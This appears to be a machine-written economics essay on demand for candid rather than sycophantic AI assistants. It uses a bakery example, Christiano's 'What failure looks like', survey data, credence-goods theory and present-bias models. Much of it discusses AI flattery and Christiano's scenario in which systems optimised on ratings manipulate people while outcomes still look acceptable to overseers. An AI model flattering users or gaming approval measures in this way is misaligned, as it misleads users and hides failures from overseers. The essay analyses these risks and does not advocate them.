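# Consumer demand for AI that serves long-term interests over momentary satisfaction

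## What the question is and what people say they want

When an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gives an answer that pleases the person asking, the answer often does that person some lasting good too, but not always. The commercial question is whether people and organisations will choose, keep and pay for an assistant that puts truth, learning or wellbeing ahead of a pleasant session. If enough of them will, developers can make money by building one. Otherwise, such assistants depend on regulators or on developers willing to earn less.

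Suppose a woman wants to leave her job and open a bakery, and she asks an AI assistant for its opinion of her business plan. The plan is weak because it assumes a rent far below the going rate on her street, leaves out her own salary, and has the shop full from the first week. The assistant could praise her energy and branding and offer to polish the wording. Or it could start with the rent, show that the bakery loses money at the real figure, and suggest getting a landlord's quote before she resigns.

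The praise probably gives her more momentary satisfaction, meaning how pleasing an answer or session feels at the time, as recorded by a rating, a click or a return visit. The list of faults probably does more for her long-term interest, meaning what she would want for herself on reflection, counting later effects as well as present ones. That judgement is hers to make. She may consider the true rent carefully and decide to take the risk anyway, and an assistant that helped her do so knowingly would still be serving her long-term interest.

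Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users more than the facts or their interests warrant. Kindness and praise for a good plan are therefore not sycophantic. A candid assistant courteously points out errors, objections and unwelcome facts. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a model instructions close to this description. They told it to correct mistakes directly, point out flawed assumptions even when nobody asked, hold its position when a user merely repeats a claim more forcefully, and be respectful rather than combative. The natural comparison is the default model, a commercial model with no added instructions to be more or less sycophantic, which is usually somewhat sycophantic already.

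If a pollster asks the baker what she wants from an assistant, she may well answer "the truth", which is a stated preference. Her revealed preference is what her choices and payments show, such as which assistant she opens the next evening and which subscription she renews. Willingness to pay measures preference in money, as the most she would give for a product. If she would pay up to $8 a month more for the candid assistant than for the flattering one, candour is worth $8 a month to her. The figure is negative if she would accept the candid one only at a discount.

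Truth, learning and wellbeing are separate goods, and demand for one is weak evidence of demand for another. An assistant that corrects the rent figure and rebuilds the spreadsheet gives the baker the truth, but she will be no better at checking a plan next year. One that makes her find the mistake herself teaches her something, but takes her an evening. Her wellbeing is broader, since it includes her savings and sleep, and it may depend on whether she discusses the plan with friends or only with a machine. The benefits also arrive at different times. A correct figure can be useful within the hour, while a skill takes weeks of effort, and a change in wellbeing may be too gradual for her to connect with any product. People may well be more willing to pay for correct figures than for learning or wellbeing.

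These wishes put pressure on a developer only if people hold the preference and act on it when the pleasant alternative is one click away. People then have to recognise the product that satisfies the preference and pay for it, and the payment has to reach the developer in a form that makes the better assistant more profitable to build. Any of these steps can fail, and a failure at a late step can look like a lack of interest from outside.

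### Why approval may win

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the field worries about systems that pursue their own goals, but the flattering assistant in the bakery case did what people wanted. The user asked for an opinion and liked the one she got, and the developer got the high ratings it wanted. Any harm would come from choosing ratings as the measure of success.

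Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of how this could go wrong on a large scale. The first part of the post contrasts two kinds of task. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep whichever works, or can build a good predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that lead to the vote. Both methods need only a result that is easy to measure soon afterwards. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't be done by trial and error, because no quick signal shows that an attempt has succeeded. The helper has to understand why a given kind of help leads to good outcomes.

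Christiano listed pairs of goals in which one is easy to measure and the other is hard, and several of these pairs resemble the two bakery answers. They include persuading people versus helping them find out what is true, reducing their feeling of uncertainty versus adding to their knowledge, and raising their reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap, he argued, because it can try an enormous number of strategies for improving whatever measure its builders choose, and it strengthens institutions that already favour what they can count. These institutions include companies, which deliver value to consumers "as measured by profit". Profit tracks value fairly well at first, but Christiano expected that under enough optimisation the two would diverge, and manipulating consumers would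 become a large part of how companies earn profit.

Christiano thought people would, for a while, notice such failures, improve the yardsticks and restrict the worst abuses. But he feared the system would grow too complicated for people to reason out the corrections, which would then rely on trial and error against some other easily measured goal. Replying to comments under the post, he imagined systems built to produce outcomes that people, watching on video, rate as acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, so ratings might give little warning.

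Christiano set the story in a world where researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, roughly the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the same comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so his post is not a forecast that obedient assistants will become flatterers. The mechanism he described also applies to consumer products, where it needs weaker assumptions. A company might know exactly how to build the candid assistant and still sell the flattering one, because it can see approval figures the same night but would have to wait two years for the bakery's accounts.

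### Why usefulness may win

The opposite view is that markets will reward AI that serves long-term interests, because people stop buying things that let them down. A baker who loses her savings on a plan that an assistant praised has a reason to cancel her subscription and warn her friends. Companies that buy assistants for their staff have more at stake and more people to check the results. A developer with a reputation for sound advice could charge for it, and rivals would have to follow. On this view, momentary approval is a poor guide to long-term revenue, and a developer that chases it will lose customers to one that does not.

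The essay *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* offers some historical support. The mathematician George Dantzig, who devised a practical method for solving large optimisation problems in the late 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The essay concludes that people apply a new tool widely, quickly notice where it solves the wrong problem, and stop using it there. It does not claim that this or its other objections are decisive.

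Carl Shulman made a related forecast in the comments on Christiano's post. He expected people with fairly well aligned AI to use it immediately to build better aligned AI, and to undo most of the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on services such as Facebook. His forecast assumes people would want the manipulation gone and would act on that as customers or voters.

The strength of the market argument depends on how soon a failure appears and whether the buyer can trace its cause. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar should be rejected. But a bakery that closes after eighteen months may have failed because of its location, the price of butter or a competitor, and its owner may never connect the failure to the encouragement an assistant gave her when she showed it her plan. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality well even after using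 it, and some advice fits that description closely. Competition should therefore discipline an assistant that writes broken code much faster than one that gives bad encouragement. The objection to Christiano is strong for products whose faults are obvious and considerably weaker for credence goods.

### What people say

The most detailed evidence on stated preferences comes from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026). The paper analyses survey answers from PRISM, a dataset that also includes the same participants' recorded conversations with language models. PRISM covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. One question asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, whatever the task, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits they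 wanted and the behaviour they did not. The answers averaged 40 words.

One researcher read all the answers and labelled each with the values it mentioned, using an adapted version of a standard scheme of human values. Truthfulness was the most common, with 729 people (49%) asking for it and nobody asking for its opposite. A broad category of helpfulness, friendliness and care came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each and protection from danger at 21%. The labels involve judgement, and a second researcher who independently labelled a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale traced much of the disagreement to a few categories, including the friendliness one, so the 23% is probably less reliable than the 49%.

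Half of respondents named truthfulness unprompted, but they meant different things by it. Most wanted answers that were "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted every side of a question laid out so they could decide for themselves, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group appealed to science and peer review. Many wanted the model to admit when it was unsure. A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or truth even if "it hurts", though they were mostly complaining about censorship and political correctness. Very little of this concerns the baker's situation, where the unwelcome fact is about the user's own work. Someone can sincerely want correct dates and sound statistics from an assistant and still hope it will praise their business plan. Some respondents asked for reassurance outright, including one who wanted the model to "validate why I may feel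 certain ways".

Learning and wellbeing hardly appear in the counts. Nine people asked for wisdom, four for health and two for self-discipline, and nobody mentioned inner harmony or meaning in life. The low counts don't show that people are indifferent to these things. The question asked how the AI should behave, which invites answers about its manners and accuracy rather than about the user's life a year later, and the labels came from a general list of values not designed to detect such wishes. The researchers also put some of these wishes under other headings, counting learning a language as usefulness and a request that the model steer distressed users towards help as friendliness and care.

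To sell, a candid assistant may need to inform users without telling them what to do. About 18% of respondents objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, and many of them wanted to make their own decisions. They might welcome the correct rent figure for a bakery they plan to open, but resent being told not to open it.

The wish for truth also varied with education. Respondents with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness, with other recorded characteristics held constant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran these comparisons to generate hypotheses, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, the first customers for candid assistants may be a particular group rather than the general public.

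### Why a survey answer is not yet demand

Survey respondents did not have to pay for truthfulness or choose between it and warmth, speed or encouragement, so they could ask for all of them at once. Their answers also reflect what came to mind first. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may leave out features they want but take for granted, and may mention others because of something they recently saw in the news. The sample was broader than most in this field, but it consisted of English-speaking crowdworkers and had limited coverage of the Global South.

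Timing also matters, because respondents were choosing standing principles, which people do calmly and in advance. The baker makes the actual choice late in the evening, with her own plan on the screen, when present bias (giving extra weight to effects felt now) may lead her to prefer the kinder answer. Naveed and Fain cite the survey for this reason, as a statement of what people want, which may differ from what they prefer in use. Their own participants were less satisfied with the model instructed to be candid.

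People who want the truth can choose it only if they recognise it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the factual claims in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the exchanges concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user was offered a choice of responses and picked the one with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and nothing suggests that either user knew about the mistakes. Knowledge of the subject made a large difference. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it invented something, and noticed the error. Another user took correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines for propaganda.

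## When a long-term preference becomes a purchase

The baker can tell a pollster in the morning that she wants the truth, use the flattering assistant that evening, and be sincere both times. Economists describe such reversals by adding one number to their usual model of impatience. We can use that number to work out when she would pay for candour, and how much.

### How the preference reverses

In the standard account, people discount later effects at a steady rate, so their preference between two dates doesn't change as the dates approach. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, gave an example of why this looks wrong. If people had to choose in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but if they faced the same choice on the morning of April 1, most would put the work off.

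The model they used to capture this, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting, has two parameters. One, δ, is ordinary impatience, which shrinks each effect a little more for every period of delay. The other, β, multiplies everything that is not happening now. In their main analysis O'Donoghue and Rabin set δ to 1, ignoring ordinary impatience, which leaves a simple rule:

value now = present effect + β × later effects

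β is 1 for someone with no present bias and lower for someone with it. In February both chores lie in the future, so a person compares 7β hours with 8β and chooses the shorter chore. On April 1 the seven-hour chore is immediate, so the comparison is 7 against 8β, and anyone with a β below 7/8 postpones.

Suppose the baker has an assistant that can flatter or be candid, and she can switch between the two with one click. In this invented example, flattery gives her 10 points of satisfaction now and takes away 8 later, for a total of 2. Candour gives her 4 now and 6 later, for a total of 10. When she sits down with her plan, flattery is worth 10 − 8β to her and candour 4 + 6β, so she picks flattery if β is below 3/7, or about 0.43. At a β of 0.4, the values are 6.8 and 6.4, so she narrowly prefers flattery. If she is asked a month ahead, all the effects are in the future and β shrinks them equally.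 Flattery is then worth 0.8 and candour 4, so she prefers candour by a wide margin.

Suppose a seller offers her, during that month, an assistant locked to candour. How much she would pay depends on whether she foresees the lapse. A sophisticated user knows she will end up with the total of 2 without the lock and 10 with it. The lock therefore adds 8 points, all of them later, and is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to her today. A naive user has the same β but believes she will choose candour when the evening comes, so she expects the lock to change nothing and pays nothing extra for it.

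| β | Flattery, in the moment | Candour, in the moment | What she picks | Most a sophisticated user pays for the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Candour | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | Candour | 0 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | Flattery | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 5.2 | Flattery | 1.6 |

The last column rises and then falls as present bias gets stronger. People with mild bias manage without the lock. People with severe bias need it most, but they offer less than people whose bias is just strong enough to make them give in, because they care least today about what it will do for them.

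The model also limits how much the user will pay for the lock. If M is the extra pleasure of flattery (here 6) and L is the extra later benefit of candour (here 14), she lapses only if M is greater than βL. The lock is worth β(L − M) to her, so she will never pay more than β(1 − β)L. That is at most a quarter of L, and for someone with a β of 0.9 it is at most 9%. Someone with a weak bias lapses only when the choice was close anyway, and correcting a close choice isn't worth much. People can therefore care a good deal about the long term and still pay little for self-control.

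How much she would agree to pay also depends on when the bill is due. The figure of 3.2 assumes that she feels the cost today. If she could sign now and pay later, with no way to cancel, she would discount the cost as heavily as the benefit and agree to pay as much as 8.

### Foreseeing the lapse

Only sophisticated users want to restrict their own later choices, so O'Donoghue and Rabin took alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that some people are sophisticated. But they also pointed to people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking yet keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. They thought most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive.

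A little naivety can remove the demand for the lock. If the baker's β is 0.4 but she believes it is 0.45, she expects to value flattery at 6.4 and candour at 6.7. She therefore expects to choose candour and offers nothing for the lock. If she believed her β was 0.42, she would foresee the lapse and offer the full 3.2. In a real population, where moods and stakes vary from day to day, naivety would still reduce demand, but more gradually.

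*Self-Control at Work* (2015) offers some encouraging evidence that people learn about their own self-control problems. Some workers in the experiment chose contracts that cut their pay for low output and offered nothing extra for high output. Workers whose effort rose most as payday approached were more likely to choose these contracts, and the link grew stronger with experience, as one would expect if people gradually discover their own weakness. However, the baker doesn't get the fairly prompt feedback that a worker gets when a lazy week reduces their pay.

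Naive users also put off the remedy. Suppose that setting up the candid assistant takes effort worth 1 point today, and that each day without it loses the user 1.2 points later on. Waiting a day leaves her worse off overall. But with a β of 0.4, a naive user compares an effort of 1 now with 0.4 × (1 + 1.2) = 0.88 for doing it tomorrow, so she waits. She makes the same comparison the next day. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that when the effort comes before the benefit, even a tiny present bias can severely harm a naive person, because she always believes that she will do the task tomorrow. A sophisticated person knows that she will be just as tempted to wait tomorrow, which gives her a reason to act now.

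Foresight can backfire when the reward comes first, as with praise. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that people who expect to give in eventually see less point in holding out, so they give in sooner. Knowing their own weakness helps people much less if no one sells a product that helps them resist it.

### What else has to hold

A user who would lapse will buy a candid product only if she prefers candour on reflection, foresees that she won't choose it in the moment, can tell which product is candid, and finds one on sale. Users with a β above 3/7 don't need that foresight, because they choose candour unaided. They would pay for it in a market that offered only flattering products, but they still have to be able to recognise it.

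Buyers will pay less for a candid product if they doubt they can recognize one. If the baker sees only a 50% chance that a product sold as candid really is, and expects ordinary flattery otherwise, the most she will pay falls from 3.2 points to 1.6. If the lock costs the seller the equivalent of 2 points to provide, no sale takes place, although both sides would have gained if she could have trusted the label.

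Supplying a lock is harder than it looks, because it works only if the user can't easily bypass it. At a β of 0.4, the baker would sacrifice up to 0.4 points in the moment to switch to flattery, so a minor nuisance such as a buried setting would hold her. At a β of 0.2, she would sacrifice up to 3.2 points. No developer can stop her from opening a rival's assistant, so any one company can sell her only something closer to an obstacle than to a lock.

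### Recognising the candid product

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers inspect before paying, and wine as an experience good, which they judge by drinking it. Buyers can't fully judge credence goods even after using them. The term covers two situations. In one, the buyer sees the result but can't tell whether she got the service she needed, as with a car repair. In the other, she can't observe the quality at all, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly.

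Advice on a bakery plan is like the car repair, because the owner will learn whether the shop survives but not whether the plan needed harder questions than the assistant asked. How the developer trained the assistant is more like the tuna. If an assistant skips the hard questions, this literature calls it undertreatment, meaning a service too slight for the buyer's problem. Overtreatment is also possible, since an assistant marketed as candid could raise many trivial objections to look rigorous, and a user who can't tell good criticism from bad may be impressed.

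Human experts exploit this ignorance fairly often. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss study in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, 50 of whom recommended some. In another study it reviews, life insurance agents in India recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time and tended to favour products that raised their commissions. These experts were pursuing their own income, whereas an assistant may flatter without anyone at the company intending it, but the buyer faces the same difficulty in both cases.

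Buyers who know more fare better. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Knowledge protected the Italian comics expert in the PRISM conversations in the same way. But the people who most need advice usually lack such knowledge, so they need another way to recognise quality.

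Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers posted prices for a cheap service and an expensive one, and buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which they needed. The seller then learned the buyer's need, chose a service and charged for it. Across 16 versions of the market, the researchers varied whether sellers had to provide a sufficient service (liability), whether buyers could check which service they had received (verifiability), whether buyers could identify sellers they had dealt with before (reputation), and whether they could choose among several sellers (competition). In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to get buyers the service they needed. In the experiment, liability had a large effect and verifiability had almost none. Reputation also had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade,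 but without liability, sellers continued to provide insufficient service.

This gives some reason to doubt that competition alone will reward candid assistants, but the parallel is loose because the sellers in the laboratory were people deciding case by case whether to cheat.

Independent tests are the most obvious remedy. Cathy Wessells, quoted in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026), observed that for credence goods, consumers generally trust an independent third party more than the producer's own claims. A tester can plant known errors in a hundred business plans and count how many the assistant points out, which the baker can't do. This test gives buyers more information than verifiability gave the laboratory buyers, who learned which service they had received but not whether they had needed it. But a test score is an average over other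 people's plans, and developers can train a model to do well on a published test or change the model after it has passed.

Reputation works better when buyers discover faults. Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers did learn the quality of what they had bought. Reputation made sellers in those experiments more honest, and competition increased their honesty further. With advice on life decisions, satisfied users may instead recommend an assistant that misled them.

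The remaining option is a guarantee, the counterpart of the liability that worked in the laboratory. The experiment's rules defined what counted as sufficient service. Outside the laboratory, a developer could promise a refund for a wrong rent figure, but could hardly promise one for a failed bakery, because the two sides could dispute the cause. Liability also does not directly prevent overtreatment. A company that had to pay for every fault its assistant missed would have reason to make the assistant list every possible fault.

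Pricing might reduce a seller's incentive to give customers the wrong thing. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses the case of a mechanic who knows more about a car than its owner does. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain the result, a mechanic who makes the same profit on a new gasket as on a new cooler has no reason to sell the wrong one, and under certain conditions the market will produce such prices by itself. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a developer earning as much from a critical answer as from a flattering one. Even under a flat monthly fee, the developer earns less from critical answers if users who hear criticism tend to cancel.

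A mechanic's motives are hidden, but a company could publish the objective it gave its AI assistant, which may offer customers a protection that human experts can't. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the credence goods model to sellers who choose an objective for a language model that serves customers on their behalf. If customers can see that the model maximises the combined gains of buyer and seller, the theory predicts that they will expect no undertreatment, since undertreatment always lowers the total. A visible objective would then protect them from undertreatment as liability does, although overcharging could persist because it only moves money from buyer to seller. The prediction depends on customers seeing the real objective, but in practice they would see the company's description of it and would need a tester to tell them whether the assistant behaves accordingly.

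### How sellers respond

A user who can't foresee her own behaviour may still pay for candour that she won't use. Suppose the naive baker's current assistant can only flatter. A month ahead, she would pay up to 3.2 for one with an option for candour, because she expects to use it. When the evening comes, she leaves the option off. The seller has made a sale based on her long-term preference without having to provide any candour.

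DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, worked out what contracts a profit-maximising firm would offer such customers. They distinguished investment goods, such as gym visits, where the effort comes before the benefit, from leisure goods, such as credit card purchases, where the pleasure comes first. The customers in their model are partly naive, so they overestimate how much they will use investment goods and underestimate how much they will use leisure goods. For investment goods, the firm does best by charging less than cost for each use and recovering the money through a fixed fee, which looks like a bargain to someone who plans to come often. For leisure goods, it charges more than cost per use, since customers expect to use them little. In both cases it adds switching costs and fees that come due late in the contract.

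By this definition, a critical review of one's own plan is an investment good and an evening of praise is a leisure good. The theory therefore suggests that companies would bundle candid features into a subscription at no extra charge per use, making them cheap for people who want them. Subscription numbers would then be a poor measure of how many people use those features, and a company that earns its fee from unused features has little reason to encourage their use. Sophisticated customers fare much better in the theory, because a firm can profit by selling them the commitment they want.

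Even a company that sincerely wants to serve its users' long-term interests has to find out what those are, and it mostly sees behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

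In their model a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. Part of her is impulsive, and with probability p an item hooks that part and carries her on to the next one whether or not she wants to continue. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. Her reflective side decides the rest of the time. After each item she still wants more with probability q. While she does, an item is worth v to her on average, and once she has had enough it is worth nothing. Each item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. A visit then has two phases, one that she wants and one in which she is stuck, which gives:

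expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away altogether.

When v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and there is no moreishness (p = 0), she looks at 5 items on average and gains 5 points. If p rises to 0.8, the session grows to 9 items but her gain falls to 1. At p = 5/6, the session reaches 10 items and her gain is zero. If p rises any further, she quits completely, after a long period in which every change appeared to please her. If p instead stays at zero and better content raises q to 0.9, the session also reaches 10 items, but she gains 10 points. A company that measures only session length cannot tell these two 10-item sessions apart.

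Companies lose business when users quit, but in this model a user quits only when she would lose nothing by leaving. A good alternative would make her quit sooner. If a rival product raises W from 1 to 1.5 in the example, she leaves once p passes 0.625, which limits how far the first company can raise p. This requires her to know that the rival is better.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company survey users to check whether those with longer sessions report more benefit or less. It can also track how many people visit, since long visits by a shrinking number of users suggest moreish content, and it can insert a break and see who leaves. If more users turn on optional breaks as the company pushes for engagement, that is also a warning sign. Because surveys yield far less data than clicks, the researchers would use surveys mainly to find out where engagement is a trustworthy measure.

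They wrote about feeds, and assistants differ from feeds in two ways. An assistant that answers well may end a session sooner. The second difference is more serious. In their model, users can judge on reflection what a visit was worth, so a survey can ask them. The baker can't judge that on the evening she shows the assistant her plan. She may sincerely report that the praise was useful, and then the survey fails for the same reason the ratings did.

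### Whether the later self deserves to win

The analysis so far counts only what the woman wants when she plans a month ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they adopt the long-run self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that the comparison is "in principle problematic", because a change can make a person better off at one time and worse off at another. It is not clear why the planner should outrank the woman who is tired, worried and wants a kind word tonight, since the 10 points of pleasure are real. It is also easy to plan on hearing criticism a month ahead, because the person who will have to sit through it is, in effect, someone else.

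O'Donoghue and Rabin's first reply is that the natural standard in most situations is what a person would wish, if fully informed, about all her future behaviour. This is close to what long-term interest means here, and it still counts present pleasure at full value. Flattery is the worse choice in the example because its total is 2 against 10. With different numbers it would be the better one, and someone facing a loss that nothing can change may do better with comfort by the same standard.

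Their second reply avoids choosing between selves by looking for outcomes that are better from every point of view. Candour on a single evening fails that test, because at a β of 0.4 the baker prefers flattery by 0.4 points when the moment comes. A rule of candour covering many evenings can pass it. Candour tonight still leaves her 0.4 points worse off, but each later evening the rule covers is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points to her now. As long as at least one more evening is to come, she would accept the rule over flattery every time, even while wanting praise tonight, though she would prefer the rule with an exception for tonight.

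Neither reply shows that immediate pleasure is suspect. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against that conclusion, noting that people sometimes most value the content they find hard to put down, and that a good host wouldn't ban chips. Nor does either reply entitle a developer to decide for the user. A restriction she chose herself has an authority that an imposed one lacks, and she may later have good reasons to undo it. A setting that takes a day to change allows for this. Changing it can't satisfy tonight's craving, because the delay puts all the consequences in the future, where candour looks better again. If she has really changed her mind, she only has to wait a day.

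## What people have paid for self-control

The lock that the baker might buy is what economists call a commitment device, a way for people to restrict or penalise their own later choices. Banks, gyms and software companies have sold such devices for years, and researchers have offered them in experiments, so there is a record of who accepts them and at what price. The share of people who accept a device is a separate measure from how much it changes their behaviour, because a device may sell well but help almost nobody if most people accept it and then get round it, and one that few people want can still support a small business if it works well for them.

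### Smoking, savings and gyms

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account in which they deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity. Only 11% of smokers offered the account accepted. Smokers offered the account, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months.

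If the offer made no difference to the 89% who declined, the whole gain came from the 11% who signed, or about 27 extra successes per hundred signers. The signers were willing to stake money on quitting, so the same contract might do less for other smokers. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK, a company offering commitment contracts online, and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

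Savings accounts that restrict withdrawals have been more popular. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank and offered such an account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of those, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more patience about distant choices than about immediate ones were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if present bias caused the demand.

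In a later Philippine experiment, *When Commitment Fails*, clients were offered an account that required them to pay in fixed regular instalments and choose their own penalty for missing them. The offer raised average bank savings about three times as much as the offer of an ordinary account with restricted withdrawals, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Clients who showed signs of understanding their own present bias were less likely to sign up and also less likely to default. The paper suggests that people who only partly understand their bias know they need a restraint but underestimate how strong it has to be, so they choose a penalty too small to hold them.

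Gym memberships show the same problem outside experiments. A flat monthly fee makes each visit free, so a member might choose it to encourage herself to go. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) examined three years of records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per expected visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, they gave up about $600 in savings.

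Some members may have thought the extra $7 a visit a fair price for the encouragement to go. The records can't show how often they would have gone with a pass, because members chose their own contracts. But people on monthly contracts, who could cancel at any time, were 17% more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year than people who had committed to a year. Paying for self-control doesn't explain that very well. Members seem instead to have overestimated how often they would go and how reliably they would cancel. Their $600 is far more than anyone in these experiments paid for a restraint that worked.

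### Why restraint rarely sells

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, pointed out that the market has produced few commitment devices without help from behavioural economists or their students. stickK, for example, was founded by two academics and a business student. In experiments, usually only a minority of people choose to restrict their future options, and they rarely pay much to do it. Laibson argued that the theory of present bias predicts this low demand once it accounts for the loss of flexibility.

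His model concerns a single task, such as joining a pension plan. The effort it takes varies from day to day, and each day of delay costs L. The day before she can start, a person may bind herself to do the task on the first possible day. If she does, she has to do it even if that turns out to be a terrible day. If she stays free she can wait for an easy day, though present bias will make her wait too long. With an average effort cost of m and a standard deviation of σ, someone who fully foresees her own bias prefers a free commitment only when:

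(√3σ − (1 − β)m)/(2 − β) < L < (√3σ + (1 − β)m)/β

Laibson set β at 0.7, a typical estimate, and m at $20, about the value of an hour's time. If the cost of acting is equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and $40 each day, she wants the commitment only when delay costs between about $11 and $37 a day. Below that range, the chance of an easy day is worth some procrastination, and above it she would act at once without a deadline. In his illustration, delay costs $5 a day, or $1,825 a year, and she still prefers no commitment. If she believes her β is 0.85, the range narrows to between $15 and $27.

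He then guessed that setting up a commitment would cost about $5 in time, trouble and fees. At that price, the demand in this example disappears, whatever the cost of delay. By his equations, she would pay at most about $2, or less than 50 cents if she is partly naive.

These figures are for a one-time task. A restraint on daily behaviour could be worth more because it has many more chances to be useful. But rigidity would also be a problem for the baker, who may be able to face criticism of her plan on most evenings but not on the evening after a funeral. Laibson called demand for restraint a special case, though he thought free or nearly free devices might well attract volunteers.

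### Whether the people who accept it mean it

Many experiments find a fair amount of demand, which is odd if theory predicts so little. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested one possible reason with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never leave anyone richer than the certain one, so the usual reason for choosing it would be to push oneself to go. 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit incentive did go more often, by 3.51 visits.

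The researchers then offered the reverse, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only for coming fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% took these contracts, though few gym members need help to exercise less. A later version of the paper found that about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, which makes little sense as a strategy for self-control.

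Carrera and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, and others like to say yes, feel they ought to, or assume the offer must be a good one. Even random mistakes inflate demand for an unpopular product. If 5% of people want a contract and one choice in ten is a mistake, 14% will take it. The researchers found 33 earlier studies of commitment contracts, and only 17 mentioned problems of this kind.

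According to the researchers' model, the contracts also left the people who took them worse off, by an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 for the three thresholds. Many missed the target and lost the money. Others put off going in the first weeks, then crammed in visits at the end to avoid losing it. Telling members truthfully that people at their gym tended to overestimate their attendance made them less likely to sign.

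The researchers also found evidence of a wish for self-control using a measure that random mistakes distort much less. Someone who expects to visit 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she bids more, she must also value being encouraged to visit more often. On average people did bid more, and the excess was between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit the incentive would bring about. How much they would pay to change their own behaviour was unrelated to whether they took a contract. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55, while people believed theirs was 0.84, so the typical member was aware of about a third of their self-control problem.

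This should lower confidence in the 28% take-up of the Philippine account, because the account carried no penalty and a client might have opened it to be polite. It matters less for the smoking result, because a smoker who puts her own money at risk for six months is probably not doing it to please a researcher.

### Limits on phones

Phones come closest to being an exception to Laibson's rule. In a lecture, Laibson (2018) listed the pure commitments that people commonly make, and software that blocks websites came first. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) describes a survey in which 64% of smartphone users thought they overused their phones and 60% wanted to change their habits. By then, Apple, Google and Facebook had all seen enough demand for self-control features to add them.

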